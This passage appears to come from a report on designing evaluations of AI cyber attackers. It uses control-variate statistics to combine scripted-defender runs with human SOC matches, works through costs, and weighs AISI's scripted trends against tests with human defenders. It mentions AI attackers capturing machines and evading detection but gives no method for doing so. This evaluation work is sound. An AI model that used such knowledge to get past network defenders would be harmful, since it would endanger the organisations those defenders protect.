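Human matches can check a ranking and correct the scripted success rate, and scripted runs can make the human result more precise. This works because some scenarios are harder for the attacker regardless of who defends.

Let y be the share of machines that the attacker takes from a human team in a scenario, and x the share it takes from the script in the same scenario. The corrected estimate for human defenders is

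ŷ = ȳ − b(x̄ − μₓ),

where ȳ and x̄ are the averages over the 20 scenarios with human matches, μₓ is the scripted average over all the scenarios, and b is the slope of a line that predicts y from x. Statisticians call x a control variate.

Suppose the attacker takes 60% of the machines from the script across all the scenarios, but 70% in the 20 scenarios that the human teams happened to draw. Those 20 are therefore easier than average for the attacker. Suppose it also takes 45% of the machines from the human teams. If b is 0.7, the corrected figure for human defenders is 45 − 0.7 × (70 − 60) = 38%. The script's 60% is far too high as an estimate for human defenders, and the uncorrected human average of 45% is a little high.

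If μₓ is well known, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the plain human average, where ρ is the correlation between x and y across scenarios. With a correlation of 0.7, this factor is 0.51, so 20 matches with the scripted runs are as informative as about 39 (20 / 0.51) without them.

| Correlation between scripted and human results | Variance that remains | 20 human matches are worth about |
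|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 105 |

Each match costs $2,800 for the analysts and $168 for the attacker, so the 19 extra matches would have cost about $56,000. The scripted runs cost about $34,000, so the correction would save money at a correlation of 0.7, but not at 0.5, where it saves only seven matches. If the tester needs the scripted runs anyway to compare models, the correction adds no further cost.

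The calculation depends on three assumptions. The 20 scenarios must be a random draw from the same set that produced μₓ. The attacker must have the same version, tools and budget in both kinds of run. Each match must have a different team, or the 20 matches will provide less information than 20 independent ones.

Treating μₓ as well known is also an idealisation. If μₓ comes from one run in each of 200 scenarios, the 20 matches are as informative as about 36 matches, instead of 39. Estimating the slope b from only 20 pairs causes a loss of similar size.

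The correlation is the greatest uncertainty, since nobody has published one for human and scripted defenders facing an AI attacker. A tester who measured 0.7 in 20 pairs could only be confident that the true value was between about 0.37 and 0.87. With the scripted runs added, the 20 human matches could therefore be as informative as anywhere from 23 to 83 human matches alone. Chance within each run also lowers the correlation, so running the script several times in each of the 20 scenarios and averaging the results helps, provided the tester does the same in the other scenarios.

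The correction for the 22-point gap between the script and the human teams applies only to the attacker that played the matches. Subtracting it from next year's scripted score could be misleading, because next year's model may be much faster or have learned the scripts, and the gap could then be very different. Testers need a few new human matches each time the attacker changes in a way that human defenders would respond to.

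### Scripts first or people first

Some testers would object to using human defenders only at the end of testing, and others to using them at all. The case for relying on scripted playbooks is strongest when the purpose is to track how quickly AI attackers are improving, as governments want to do. If a script misstates the risk by the same amount in every test, the error has little effect on the measured rate of improvement.

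AISI accepts such an error in its suite of short cyber tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, although it knows that this understates what they can do. The comparable results allowed AISI to estimate in February 2026 that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

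A series of tests with human defenders could hardly produce such a trend. The teams would learn, their tools would improve and the staff would change, so a fall in the attacker's score could mean a weaker model or a better SOC. New models also arrive too often for such tests. AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks, and recruiting 20 fresh teams for each would be infeasible. Scripts can test every version, including models newer than the scripts.

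But the error has to stay constant, and AISI's results show how it can change. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can manage. A script that every new model beats would be just as uninformative. Irregular's flat evasion scores also suggest that a trend measured without skilled defenders could rise steeply while the danger to organisations that have them rose slowly.

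The case for starting with human defenders is that precision doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Ten thousand more undefended runs would leave AISI as unsure as before about defended networks, while a handful of matches against a good team could reduce that uncertainty. Ghanem (2025) made a related complaint in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, where he wrote that the simple hacking puzzles used before cyber ranges were insufficient for evaluating advanced AI systems, partly because they represented defensive monitoring poorly.

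Starting with scripts also builds in their author's guesses about what matters. If real teams usually stop an AI attacker by phoning the owner of a stolen account, and no script can make a phone call, every scripted result will leave out the most important defence. The tester may not discover this until the last stage, after spending most of the budget.

This last argument is the most persuasive, but it calls for human defenders only in a few matches at the start. A tester could hold three or four free-play matches before writing any scripts, note what the teams saw and did, and write the scripts from those notes. Without these matches, the scripts may not resemble any real team. Four matches would cost about $11,000 in analysts' pay, a third of the price of running one model through 200 scripted scenarios.
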